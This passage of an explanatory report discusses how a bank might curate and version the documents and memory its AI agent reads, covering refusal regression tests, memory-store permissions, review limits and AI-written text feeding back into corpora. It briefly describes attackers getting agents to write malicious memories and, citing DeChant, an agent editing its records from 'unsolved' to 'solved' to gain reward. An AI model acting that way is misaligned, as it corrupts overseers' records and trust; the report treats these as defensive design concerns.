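| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An article containing the answer raised the rate by 31 to 67 points. Related articles lowered it for three models and raised it slightly for the other two. Three safety classifiers also judged how harmful the responses were. Every model's responses were most harmful when it had an article containing the answer. With related articles, only Qwen's responses were clearly more harmful than without documents.

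The two studies partly disagree about harmless documents. An and colleagues found that nine of eleven models gave more unsafe responses when given such documents. Their judges may have rated some paragraphs harmless even though they contained a usable answer, and the two studies used different models and methods of judging. Neither study tested a current frontier model with a company's own documents.

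A document that contains the answer poses a clearer risk, and a bank could easily add one. A guide that teaches staff how a scam works also explains how to run it. The fraud team would be right to approve the guide, so the bank has to test what the agent does with it.

### A release test with 500 requests

Suppose the bank has a fixed list of 500 requests that its agent should refuse. The agent refuses 495 of them with the old snapshot and 480 with the new one. Comparing the results request by request gives four groups: requests refused with both snapshots, with only the old one, with only the new one, and with neither.

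| | Refused with new snapshot | Not refused with new snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with old snapshot | 477 | 18 |
| Not refused with old snapshot | 3 | 2 |

The agent's replies vary from run to run, so some of these changes could be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two results on the same cases, uses only the requests whose result changed. If b is the number of refusals lost and c the number gained, the statistic is

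(b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 3)² / 21 ≈ 10.7

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. If the snapshots were equally safe, each changed request would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twenty-one tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 only about once in 670 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The refusal rate fell by 3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 4.8), and the number of requests the agent failed to refuse quadrupled from 5 to 20.

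To find the document responsible for the 18 lost refusals, the curator would read the passages that the retriever returned for those requests. If most of them come from the fraud guide, the bank could rewrite the guide or restrict it to staff, and then repeat the test. It should also test the agent on a second list of requests that the curator hasn't used while editing, because edits made to pass the first list may fix the agent's responses to only those requests.

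Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to answer from one that can't find the answer in its documents. Some of the old refusals by the bank's agent may have been of the second kind. If so, the score of 495 made the agent look more cautious than it was, and the new guide exposed a weakness that was already there.

The bank has to do new runs of both snapshots on the whole list. If it built the list from requests that the old snapshot had once refused and reused those results, some of the refusals would have been due to chance, so losses would outnumber gains even if safety hadn't changed.

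A test of this size can also miss a small decline. When few results change, the formula is only a rough guide, and calculating the exact coin-toss probability is more reliable. By that calculation, six losses with no gains would be statistically significant, at about 3%, but five would not, at about 6%. One of those five could still be serious, such as giving out another customer's account details, so the bank might block a release over a single failure of that kind. The bank also needs to check the ordinary banking tasks from step 5, because an agent that refused everything would score 500.

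### Permissions on Anthropic's platform

Anthropic's platform, for example, has some of these controls built in. A memory store is a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it works. The developer chooses the agent's access when attaching a store to a session. If access is read-only, the file system rejects the agent's writes, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

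The default, however, is read-write. In the June 2026 version of the page, Anthropic warned that this is risky for agents that handle untrusted input, such as user prompts, web pages or the output of outside tools. An attacker could get such an agent to write malicious text, which later sessions would then read as trusted memory. Anthropic recommended read-only access for reference material and for any store the agent doesn't need to change.

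A session can use up to eight stores, each with its own access setting. Anthropic's product announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users. The bank could keep its policies in the shared store and each customer's preferences in a separate writable one.

The read-only setting applies to one session's use of a store. Another session can attach the same store with write access, and developers can edit it directly. These changes reach the other sessions that share the store, so a read-only store on this platform is not necessarily a snapshot. To get a snapshot, the bank could create a new store for each release, attach it as read-only everywhere and make sure that nobody edits it. Archiving the store would stop all changes, but the bank could then no longer attach it to new sessions.

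Every change creates a version that records who changed what and when. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, but keeps the recent versions of documents still in the store for longer. No single command restores an old version, so a developer has to retrieve the old text and write it back. After a bad refresh, the developer has to do this for each affected document, though a script could do it.

The longer storage period covers only documents still in the store. Documents deleted by mistake in a refresh could therefore be the hardest to recover. A bank that refreshes its corpus every quarter would need to export the old versions, as the page advises for anyone who wants a longer history.

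Developers can also erase the content of an old version while keeping the record of who made the change, which is useful when a password leaks or a customer requests deletion. The platform's "dreaming" process, which consolidates memories, writes to a separate store so a developer can inspect the result before using it.

Few research systems offer rollback. Ding and colleagues, who reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, call it the rarest capability.

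Permissions can also become outdated. The Amazon Web Services guide *Secure agent memory and state* lists access rules that nobody revisits after deployment as a common fault. It also lists checking only what arrives through the public interface, which lets tool outputs and consolidated memories enter unchecked. A bank could make the same mistake by reviewing its policy documents carefully but not checking what an import job adds to the corpus.

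### Should agents edit their own memories?

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, would go further than a default setting. He proposes four principles for records of an agent's past:

1. Users should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add or delete them.
3. Users should be able to separate the memories from the rest of the system.
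4. Agents should not be able to edit them.

DeChant writes that an agent should not be able to "add, delete, or change its memories". He accepts that something has to write a memory when an event happens. He probably means that software records the episode and the agent does not alter the record afterwards.

His reason is that an agent could otherwise cheat. Suppose training rewards the bank's agent for the number of cases it reports as solved, and the report is based on its memory. The agent could then get more reward by changing "unsolved" to "solved" in its records than by solving another case.

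This principle would rule out both Anthropic's read-write setting and the write loop in the bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues. An agent could still use experience by searching the original records. In the experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, such records usually worked better than lessons that a model had rewritten.

But an accurate record can still be harmful. If an attacker's email contains a false payment instruction, an accurate log of the session contains it too. The principle protects the record of what happened, but the bank would still have to check whether the recorded claims are true and safe to act on.

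DeChant admits that letting users edit memories partly conflicts with keeping them unaltered. He suggests that users might add episodes the agent never experienced, as good examples or as warnings. Such additions could improve the agent's behaviour, but the memory would no longer be an accurate history. An operator could avoid the conflict by keeping the examples in a separate collection and labelling them by author.

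DeChant also argues that an agent's own history is easier to withhold from it than public information, which it may find online. This limits what a curator can withhold. If the bank removes a public page from the corpus but leaves the agent with web search, the agent may find the page anyway. DeChant argues for the paper's principles without testing them, and calls for experiments.

### An untested gate for memory

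Another approach lets the agent propose changes but puts a check between the agent and its memory. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call their version Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM. If ΔM is the agent's proposed addition, the memory becomes

new M = old M ∪ ΔM, if ΔM does not contradict the core facts

new M = old M, otherwise

The core facts are a protected set of statements. When the agent searches its memory, a filter removes entries that are too old, come from an untrusted source, or belong to someone whose data the current user may not see. The system also keeps a log of raw observations that nobody can alter, and periodically uses it to correct the working memory.

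Lam and colleagues bound how far the memory can drift from the truth. If each update adds an error of at most ε, T updates can add up to T · ε. Correcting the memory every N updates keeps the error below about N · ε plus any error the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 updates, the limit is 1 without corrections and about 0.02, plus that remaining error, with a correction every 20 updates.

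This result assumes that each correction brings the error back down to a fixed level. An experiment would mainly need to establish whether a language model can do that reliably. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a set of design principles and have not built or tested it. They offer three hypotheses for others to test, including one that the checks will slow down writing.

Cerruti and colleagues tested regular rebuilding of memory, which is close to the correction step. Their good results somewhat support keeping the log, but they don't show that a contradiction check would work.

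The check would let through a stranger's emailed claim that a customer wants her invoices forwarded to a certain address, because the claim contradicts no core fact. The filter on sources might stop it later, but only if the record still shows where the claim came from.

The check could also block true information. If the old card fee is a core fact, the gate will reject the new fee until somebody updates the core facts. Lam and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user moves house and the new address conflicts with the stored one. Somebody therefore has to maintain the core facts, which amount to a small read-only corpus with its own curator.

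### Can human review keep pace?

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) calls human oversight "indispensable" in any curation effort and recommends that people validate what automated systems produce. It supports this with examples but doesn't measure how much material reviewers can handle.

The US National Vulnerability Database is a public list of software security flaws run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST used to aim to analyse every entry and add details such as a severity score and the affected products. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff couldn't keep up, even though they completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026).

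Since April 2026, NIST has analysed only entries that meet its priority criteria, although people can ask it to look at others. It moved most of its backlog into a "not scheduled" category. It also now re-analyses a changed entry only when it knows that the change affects its own work. Changes can also go unreviewed in a corpus that collects outside pages if its curator approves a page once and never checks it again.

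Analysing a security flaw takes more work than checking a fee, and NIST can't control how many flaws people report. The bank has an easier job because it writes most of its own policies. At ten minutes each, reading all 698 documents in the *τ-Knowledge* collection would take about 116 hours. If a refresh changed 20 of them, reading those would take a little over three hours.

For a very large corpus, the arithmetic is hopeless. At one minute each, the 21 million passages in the Wikipedia index that Lewis and colleagues used would take about 175 years of full-time work. A curator could review only the changes, or a random sample of them. If a share p of the changed documents is faulty, a sample of n will include at least one faulty document with probability

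1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sampling can reveal a careless source or a broken import job, but it is a poor defence against an attack. A sample of 300 documents will include at least one faulty document about 95% of the time if 1% of the documents are faulty, but only 3% of the time if an attacker has planted a single document among 10,000 changes.

Software could read every document and send suspicious ones to a human reviewer, but many attacks would never reach that person. Even the best filter that Dash and colleagues tested missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts or records.

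An agent could also curate the corpus. *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026), which studies agents in this role, notes that evaluations of published systems measure how well an agent performs with the resulting store but never measure the store itself. An automated curator could therefore score well while admitting false documents that none of the test tasks used.

The bank could require a named person to approve every change to its own policies, and rely on automated checks, sampling and release tests for outside pages. If it also wants a person to approve the outside pages, it will have to limit how many it collects.

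## Does a periodic refresh amount to learning?

Suppose the bank replaces its corpus on the first day of every month. Between refreshes the agent can't change anything it reads, and its weights stay the same all year. By December it may still handle lost cards much better than it did in January. Whether this counts as learning depends on how one defines learning.

### A broad and a narrow definition

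On the broad definition, learning is any lasting change that makes a system better at its tasks, wherever the improvement came from, so every useful refresh counts as learning. If the agent quotes the wrong card fee before a refresh and the right one after it, the agent has learned the fee, even though an employee typed it into the document.

On the narrow definition, a system learns only when it changes because of what happened while it did its work. A rule that the agent wrote after cancelling the wrong card counts as learning. The fee update doesn't, because the bank would have made it even if the agent had never dealt with a customer.

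Researchers use both meanings, sometimes side by side. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, tested whether agents with frozen weights can build on earlier work over 600 professional assignments. They describe learning as

(new weights, new stored state) = U( old weights, old stored state, experience )

where U is the update. With frozen weights, only the stored state changes. "Experience" covers any data that goes into the update, "whether obtained through interaction or provided externally", so a new fee document would count. But their separate definition for language-model agents mentions only records of interaction and feedback, which is close to the narrow meaning.

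The two definitions also give different results when an agent gets worse. If an agent gets a good rating for one improper refund and then starts refunding everybody, it has learned in the narrow sense, because its experience changed it, but not in the broad sense, because it became worse at its job. Operators can use the broad definition to judge whether an agent is keeping up with the world, and the narrow one to judge whether its own mistakes can get back into the text it reads.

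### A test for the narrow definition

The narrow definition is hard to apply to a refresh, because many people and programs may have contributed to the new snapshot. The test below is a proposal made here, not an established standard. Write the next snapshot as

next M = U( M, E, T )

M is the old snapshot. E is the outside material available at the time, such as new laws, the bank's fee decisions and public web pages. T is the agent's records: the logs of its episodes, with any ratings, corrections or follow-up work they led to. U is the whole refresh procedure, including the people who take part in it. The refresh is learning in the narrow sense if

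U( M, E, T′ ) ≠ U( M, E, T )

for some other set of records T′ that the agent could have had. In other words, keep the outside world as it was and imagine a different month of conversations. If the corpus could have come out differently, the refresh is learning.

Writable memory is the special case in which U runs after every episode and T is the record of that episode. Waiting a month to run U changes how much T contains, but not whether T has an effect. *Continual Learning Exam* also allows one update to draw on many interactions.

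E has to include everything the curator could have used. If it included only the documents the curator chose, E would already reflect any choice based on the agent's logs, and the test would not detect the logs' influence.

The test applies to the procedure, so a procedure that adds a guide whenever the logs contain five failures on one subject counts as learning even in a month without failures. To find out how experience affected a particular refresh, the bank could run it with and without the records and compare the two snapshots. If a language model writes part of the snapshot, runs on identical records will also differ, so the bank would need several runs of each kind.

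A refresh that uses no records of the agent's activity can still preserve lessons from earlier records, because those lessons are already in M. If the January refresh drew on the agent's logs and the February refresh did not, the February snapshot still depends on what happened before the January refresh, unless somebody removed the material that came from the logs.

### Five kinds of refresh

All five refreshes count as learning under the broad definition if they make the agent better at its work. The table shows whether each one passes the narrow test.

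| Refresh | Would different records change the result? | Learning in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A new edition of a statute book | No | No |
| Documents added because logs showed failures | Yes, through the choice of documents | Yes |
| Resolved tickets indexed as guidance | Yes, if they came from the agent's cases | Yes, in that case |
| One agent's memory given to others as a read-only store | Yes, if the first agent's records count | Yes for the whole service, no for a reader on its own |
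| The same documents with a retriever retrained on usage | Yes, through the ranking | Yes, if the snapshot includes the retriever |

A new edition of the statute book would be the same whatever the agent had done, because legislators don't consult the bank's logs. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a real agent roughly like this one. Its index holds 847 passages from thirteen legal instruments. Its developers built the index once, and the agent keeps no memory of past cases.

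That agent does have a component named "long-term memory". When the developers set it up, a language model summarised the three passages closest to the query "what are the key points of this document?", and the summary has not changed since. So a model wrote part of what the agent reads, but none of the cases the agent handled affected it. Rebuilding the summary after an amendment to the law would not be learning in the narrow sense either.

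Eko, the agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), is at the other extreme. It gets an environment but no tasks, demonstrations or rewards from outside, and it writes notes on the techniques it discovers. Deleting a note removes the skill it describes. Nearly everything in Eko's store comes from T.

Suppose a bank's staff see in the logs that the agent failed 40 questions about travel insurance, so they add the insurer's existing brochure to the corpus. The brochure's text comes entirely from outside the bank, but the staff chose it because of the agent's failures. If the agent had failed on mortgages instead, they would have added a mortgage guide.

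This is a weak form of learning, because the records affect which text is added but not its content. The agent's false beliefs can't get into the brochure. Its blind spots can still shape the corpus, because a subject gets no new document if nobody notices the agent failing on it.

When a bank's AI agent can't solve a case, an employee takes over, and the bank may later index the solution as guidance. Tablan and colleagues compare the corrections in their bank experiment to this kind of resolved ticket. The employee supplies the answer, but the ticket exists because the agent failed, so a different month of conversations would have given the bank different tickets to index.

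Tickets from a call centre where the agent never worked are outside material, even if they look exactly like tickets from the agent's own cases. A bank that mixes the two needs to record where each ticket came from, or it can't tell how much of its corpus came from the agent's cases.

Mistral Large solved more banking tasks when it read a frozen store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. Mistral's own records had no effect on that store, so Mistral on its own did not learn in the narrow sense. But an operator running both models would have used Sonnet's experience to change how Mistral behaves.

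The answer therefore depends on whose records go into T. A sensible boundary is everything the operator runs as one service. With a narrower boundary, the bank could alternate two agents monthly, let each read only the other's memory, and claim that neither learns.

An agent can also read from a read-only corpus that it wrote itself. Anthropic suggests that when a memory store has outgrown its purpose, a developer can attach it as read-only and give the agent a new store for new entries.

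**A retrained retriever.** The bank keeps the same documents but trains its retriever on which passages customers found helpful, so in f( input, R(M, q) ), only R changes. The agent's replies now depend on past conversations, which a test covering only the documents would miss. The test's snapshot therefore has to include the index, the retriever and its settings. *Continual Learning Exam* also counts learned retrieval state as part of what an agent learns.

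In the bank experiment's memory system, agents rate the entries they retrieve. The system uses these ratings to estimate how much to trust each entry, which affects later rankings. When Tablan and colleagues froze a store for another model to read, they switched off both writing and ratings. An employee who compared only the documents before and after a month of ratings would find no change, even if passages about waiving fees had moved to the top of the rankings because customers liked them.

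### Anthropic's "dreaming"

Anthropic's documentation page *Dreams* describes a way to refresh an agent's memory using its own past sessions. A developer supplies an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 session transcripts. A language model merges duplicate entries, replaces outdated ones and adds new insights from the transcripts. The job usually takes a few minutes to a few hours and produces a new store, which the developer can attach to future sessions or delete. The feature is still a research preview.

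In the test's terms, the existing store is M and the transcripts are T. The only outside material is the developer's instructions, such as a request to focus on coding style, and what the model already knows. Different transcripts would produce a different store, so dreaming is learning in the narrow sense.

This works even if the agent can't write to its memory, because the platform keeps a transcript of each session. The bank could attach its store as read-only all month, run a dream on the last night, and attach the result as read-only the next morning. The agent would then learn every month without writing to its memory during a session.

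A bank with 1,000 conversations a day produces about 30,000 transcripts a month, and one dream can use at most 100, about a third of one percent. Somebody has to choose which ones, and that choice shapes what the agent learns. The bank could run many dreams in a row, but each would rewrite the output of the one before. That looks more like the repeated consolidation that lowered accuracy on grid puzzles than like a single pass over the original records.

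Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) says that dreaming can update memory automatically or only after the developer reviews the changes. It also reports that completion rates at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests after its agents began to remember workarounds for file types and tools. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting rate. A sixfold rise is possible only if agents had been completing fewer than about 17% of the tasks, so the result provides little evidence about agents that already work well.

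Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement in more detail in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. They had an agent attempt training tasks without memory and recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. A language model then wrote up to three lessons from each attempt. After that, the memory stayed fixed and read-only, and the agent used it on new tasks from five benchmarks.

| What the agent could read | Average score |
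|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 |
| The lessons | 87.0 |
| The lessons, with links to the attempts behind them | 90.2 |

The researchers built the agent's memory from its earlier attempts, and this memory raised its score by 7.5 to 10.7 points even though the agent couldn't write to it during the tests. In the narrow sense, the agent learned when the researchers built the memory.

### Wikis that a language model maintains

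Karpathy (2026), in *LLM Wiki*, proposes a different kind of store, in which a language model writes linked wiki pages from source documents and keeps the pages up to date. A person collects the sources, which the model may read but not change, and rarely writes any pages. A single new source might lead the model to revise 10 to 15 pages.

If the model only processes new sources, the wiki is closer to the statute book than to an agent's memory. It may contain the model's errors, but people's past questions don't affect it. Karpathy also recommends filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages. The wiki then depends on what people asked and how the model replied, so updating it is learning in the narrow sense.

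*Knowledge Compounding* (2026) treats this step, which it calls search write-back, as essential to the wiki's growth, and reports that none of the open-source versions it reviewed had it. One program sold or shared as an "LLM wiki" may therefore pass the test while another fails it.

Karpathy's regular "health check" is harder to classify. The model looks for contradictions, outdated claims and gaps, and suggests new sources. If it finds a gap by comparing pages, only M matters. If it finds one because people kept asking a question the wiki didn't cover, the case is the same as that of the travel insurance brochure.

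The system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) keeps an "Error Book" of mistakes that software finds while a model compiles wiki pages. These records constrain how the model writes and repairs later pages. This happens without user questions, so the experience belongs to the curating model and not to the agent that answers questions. On the boundary suggested above, that experience still counts if one operator runs both the model and the agent.

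*Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes a working system that Jones uses to organise the programmes of several conferences. An agent turns event materials and online discussions into pages on speakers, sessions and trends, and it alone merges, updates and retires those pages. Jones calls the result memory, which it is in the everyday sense, but most of it is a digest of outside material that would look much the same if nobody had ever asked the agent a question.

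Who wrote a text is a poor guide to whether adding it in a refresh counts as learning. A ticket that an employee files only because the agent failed reflects the agent's experience, even though a person wrote all of it. A wiki written entirely by a model may draw on none of that experience.

### What delay, review and exclusion achieve

An example with invented numbers shows what a monthly refresh can and can't prevent. On 3 March, the bank's agent wrongly learns from one conversation to freeze every lost card, whatever the transactions show. Once in use, the lesson affects 50 conversations a day, and staff find it after seven days.

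Staff find the lesson after 350 conversations in either case: on 10 March if the agent writes it to memory at once, or on 8 April if it is held until the refresh on 1 April.

| Arrangement | Conversations affected, on average |
|---|---|
| The agent writes the lesson at once | 350 |
| Monthly refresh without review | 350 |
| Monthly refresh, review catches 90% of wrong lessons | 35 |
| Monthly refresh without agent-derived material | 0 |

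Delay alone only moves the harm to April. It helps if somebody uses the time, for example to test the new snapshot, or if staff happen to discover the mistake in March. Delay also slows feedback, because all the March conversations use the same snapshot and the wrong lesson can't influence the records the agent learns from next. With a monthly refresh, an agent can build on its own mistake at most twelve times a year, whereas an agent that writes at once can do so the same afternoon.

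A monthly refresh also delays good lessons. If they arise evenly through the month, the average delay is 15 days, so a lesson that would improve five conversations a day comes too late for an average of 75.

Review makes a large difference, but the figure of 35 conversations is an average. The reviewer has a 90% chance of stopping a wrong lesson before it affects anyone, and a 10% chance of missing it, in which case all 350 conversations go wrong. If the agent produced ten wrong lessons in a month and each review were independent, the probability of catching all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

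A real reviewer might do better or worse than 90%, depending partly on what they can see. Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed at a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. According to an AI judge, the agent failed because it followed a stored entry in 52% of the cases, and in 20% the entry was wrong. In one household task, the agent had a stored rule that the job was done once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The rule sounds plausible, and only the record of the original attempt shows that it is false.

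Wrong or misapplied entries caused 13 such failures when the agent could open those records and 26 when it had the same lessons without them. The agent with records was also instructed to check them, so access may not explain the whole difference. A human reviewer would need the same links, and the bank could require every proposed lesson to link to its source conversation.

**Exclusion** reduces the harm from this lesson to zero, but it also removes the good lessons. Suppose the April refresh would also have contained nine good lessons, each improving five conversations a day. Over 30 days that is 1,350 improved conversations, or 1,215 if the reviewer wrongly rejects a tenth of the benefit. Compared with review, exclusion prevents 35 bad conversations on average and gives up 1,215 improved ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad conversation does at least about 35 times as much harm as an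 improved one does good. A misquoted fee is unlikely to do that much harm, but revealing another customer's account details might. The bank could therefore exclude agent-derived material on identity checks and admit reviewed lessons on card fees.

Strict exclusion is also hard to carry out. Agent-derived material includes the travel insurance brochure, because the bank chose it after reading the agent's logs. To keep such documents out, staff would have to decide what the corpus needs without looking at how the agent performs, which few operators would accept. A looser rule could ban text that the agent wrote but let staff read the logs. This keeps the agent's wording out of the corpus, but an employee who believes a mistaken log can still add the same mistake in their own words. Even the strict rule covers only material the bank knows is agent-derived, and AI-written text can come back unrecognized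 through the public web.

### Does human approval make the learning human?

One objection is that if an employee reads and approves every change, the employee has learned something and updated a document, as with the card fee, and the agent only reads the result.

But the employee is part of U. If the same employee applied the same standards to lessons from a different month of conversations, they would approve a different snapshot. A reviewer who rejects nine in ten wrong lessons and approves the good ones improves what the agent learns without changing where it comes from. Approval would remove the dependence on T only if the reviewer's decisions led to the same snapshot whatever the agent had done, for instance if the reviewer rejected every lesson.

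An agent can learn without controlling how it learns, just as a pupil does when a teacher sets the exercises and marks the answers. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning systems in five tiers. In the lowest tier, rules fixed in advance determine which experience the agent learns from, when it updates and what it keeps.

The objection is stronger for tickets and brochures, where people supply all the text. Arguably, the bank's staff have learned from the agent's failures, and the agent has learned through the staff. The test gives only a yes or no, so it treats one brochure the same as a thousand rules copied from the agent's notes. Comparing the snapshots with and without the records would show how much of the corpus depends on those records.

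A periodic refresh leaves the model's weights unchanged, but so does writable memory, which *Memento-Skills* calls "deployment-time learning". Someone could consistently object that in both cases only the documents have "learned". But if a rule counts as learning when the agent saves it, it is hard to see why the same rule would not count when a scheduled job delivers it.

Approval does change the quality of the lessons and who is responsible for them. Roynard (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, warns that approval alone would let models that flatter people promote lessons that are agreeable but wrong. Under Roynard's proposal, a new fact replaces an old one, with a record of both, while a lesson gains standing only as evidence accumulates. A lesson from one episode remains a prediction. It becomes a core pattern when at least three independent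 sessions support it, and it resists further change once it has survived ten or more rounds of consolidation without contradiction. These thresholds are adjustable, and Roynard doesn't test whether they keep wrong lessons out.

Independent evidence for a rule is hard to get once the agent follows it. After the bank's agent adopts the rule to freeze lost cards, it will build up dozens of sessions in which it froze a card and the customer hung up satisfied, but those sessions don't test the rule. A monthly refresh helps because the agent handles all the March conversations before the rule reaches its corpus. If three cases in March turned out well when the agent happened to freeze the card, and staff checked the accounts afterwards, they are better evidence for the rule than thirty cases in April in which the agent was already following it.

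## What happens when AI-written text returns to the corpus?

An agent without write permission can still influence what it later reads, because other people may publish its answers. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent about travel insurance, and the agent replies that the standard policy covers trips of up to 90 days, a figure it has made up. The customer runs a travel site and turns the reply into an article. The bank's import job copies pages from that site, so the article enters the April snapshot. When somebody else asks the same question in May, the retriever ranks the article highly because it answers the question directly. The agent repeats the 90-day figure and can now cite the article as its source.

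Unlike deliberate poisoning, this loop needs no attacker. It can form entirely inside the bank, when an employee asks the agent to draft a help page and then adds the draft to the corpus. For a small corpus, this route is probably more common than the public web.

### How much AI-written text might a curator collect?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and is corrected for AI detector errors. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, such as Wikimedia, and 27.5% on the least linked, such as those of small businesses. It was also lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites. A curator who sticks to established sources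 will therefore collect less AI-written text, but still some.

AI search tools also cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) reported a much higher figure for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions asked for comparisons of things such as products or businesses. On their other questions the January figure was 20.6%, so the choice of questions may explain much of the gap. The two studies also used different detectors.

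### Simulating the loop

Druck and Smith used 1,019 questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, along with the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering them. In each round, a model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered the question ten times from its sources. It then expanded one or more of those answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round.

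A question counts as collapsed when the ten answers in a round essentially agree. For comparison questions, all ten must name exactly the same items. For open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, GPT-5.2 must classify every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases. The table combines all models and both kinds of question.

| Simulation | Change in each round | Runs | Collapsed in round 1 | Collapsed at the end |
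|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every source | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original source | 368 | 7% | 87% |
| Search | One article joins a pool, and a search picks the ten best passages | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |

Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. In a control without new articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict. Druck and Smith stopped the larger Search runs once the answers had agreed completely for four rounds, so they couldn't see whether any of those runs recovered later.

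An answer that never varies can still be correct. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because the answers to those should agree from the start. The range of alternatives disappeared in the simulations, and which ones survived was partly arbitrary. When the model listed the best video games, all ten first-round answers included *Half-Life*, and by round ten none did. In nine repeat runs of the Twitch question, a different set of streamers survived each time.

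Some of this would happen even if a model treated all its sources alike. Suppose half the agent's answers recommend account A and half recommend account B. Ten of those answers become the sources for the next round, and the agent then recommends each account as often as its sources do. Ten random answers split exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time, and the next round starts from the uneven split. If D is the chance that two answers differ and n is the number of answers copied, then on average after t rounds

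D(t) = D(0) · (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 10, the chance falls from 50% to about 17% in ten rounds. Eventually only one account remains, even though neither is better than the other.

### The effect of a single article

The simulated collapse was faster than that. In Replace One, GPT-5.2's answers had collapsed on 3 of 101 comparison questions before any new article appeared, and on 23 after one article replaced one of the five to ten sources. In Replace All, where articles replaced every source at once, they had collapsed on 29 at the same point.

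Druck and Smith call an article "self-authored" when a model wrote it from its own answer to the same question. GPT-5.2 cited 38.9% of its self-authored articles, compared with 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones.

The self-authored articles might have been cited more often because they were better, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They then compared only sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. GPT-5.2 cited 38.2% of the 75 self-authored articles in this group and 13.3% of the 118 original pages. In a regression that controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate, while AI authorship in general added nothing measurable.

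Druck and Smith suspect that the model is biased towards its own work. They say they can't tell whether it is biased towards its own style or towards a conclusion it would have reached anyway, and they have not tested whether one model is biased towards another's articles. A more ordinary possible explanation is that each article covers the question more fully than any single page, because it was based on an answer that had already combined several sources. A five-point scale corrects for this only crudely. Collapse was less common when the search system cut documents into smaller pieces, which fits this explanation because a small piece is less likely to contain a whole answer.

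*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment that found less self-bias. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were given factual questions with human passages and AI rewrites of them. The models showed no overall preference for their own text when answering, and a passage's accuracy mattered more than who wrote it. However, Llama 2 still rated AI-written passages as more relevant.

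Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, which has a tool for tracking prompts. The company may benefit from attention to the subject because marketers try to influence AI answers to comparison questions. Druck and Smith have released their raw data, so others can check the scoring.

Different models can also come to resemble each other. Wang and Pang (*LLM Web Dynamics*, 2025) simulated several models that shared one retrieval database and found that the models' outputs converged. If the agents of several banks read the same outside pages, a customer who consults more than one of them may get the same answer each time.

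### More AI text, similar accuracy

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), all of the search company NAVER, measured whether the answers were still correct. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with reference answers, and gathered ten web pages for each through Google. They then added twenty articles per question, one at a time, each written by GPT-5-nano, a cheap model, from a random selection of the ten original pages. Either BM25 or a language model ranked the results.

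| AI share of the pool | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

When AI-written articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they took about four-fifths of the top ten results. Accuracy barely changed, and a difference of a point or two on 1,000 questions could easily be chance.

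The articles deserved some of those places. They were correct more often than the original pages, at 66.8% compared with 51.7%. Yu and colleagues had also told the generator to include distinctive keywords from those pages, which raise BM25 scores. The paper describes a collapse in the diversity of sources, but it measures only the AI share, not diversity directly. The worry is still reasonable, because every article remixed the same ten pages. If an agent finds eight articles that agree, they may all draw on a single original source.

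In a second test, the added articles contained deliberately altered facts. These articles took up 19–24% of BM25's top ten once they made up at least half the pool, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out.

### Do retrievers prefer AI-written text?

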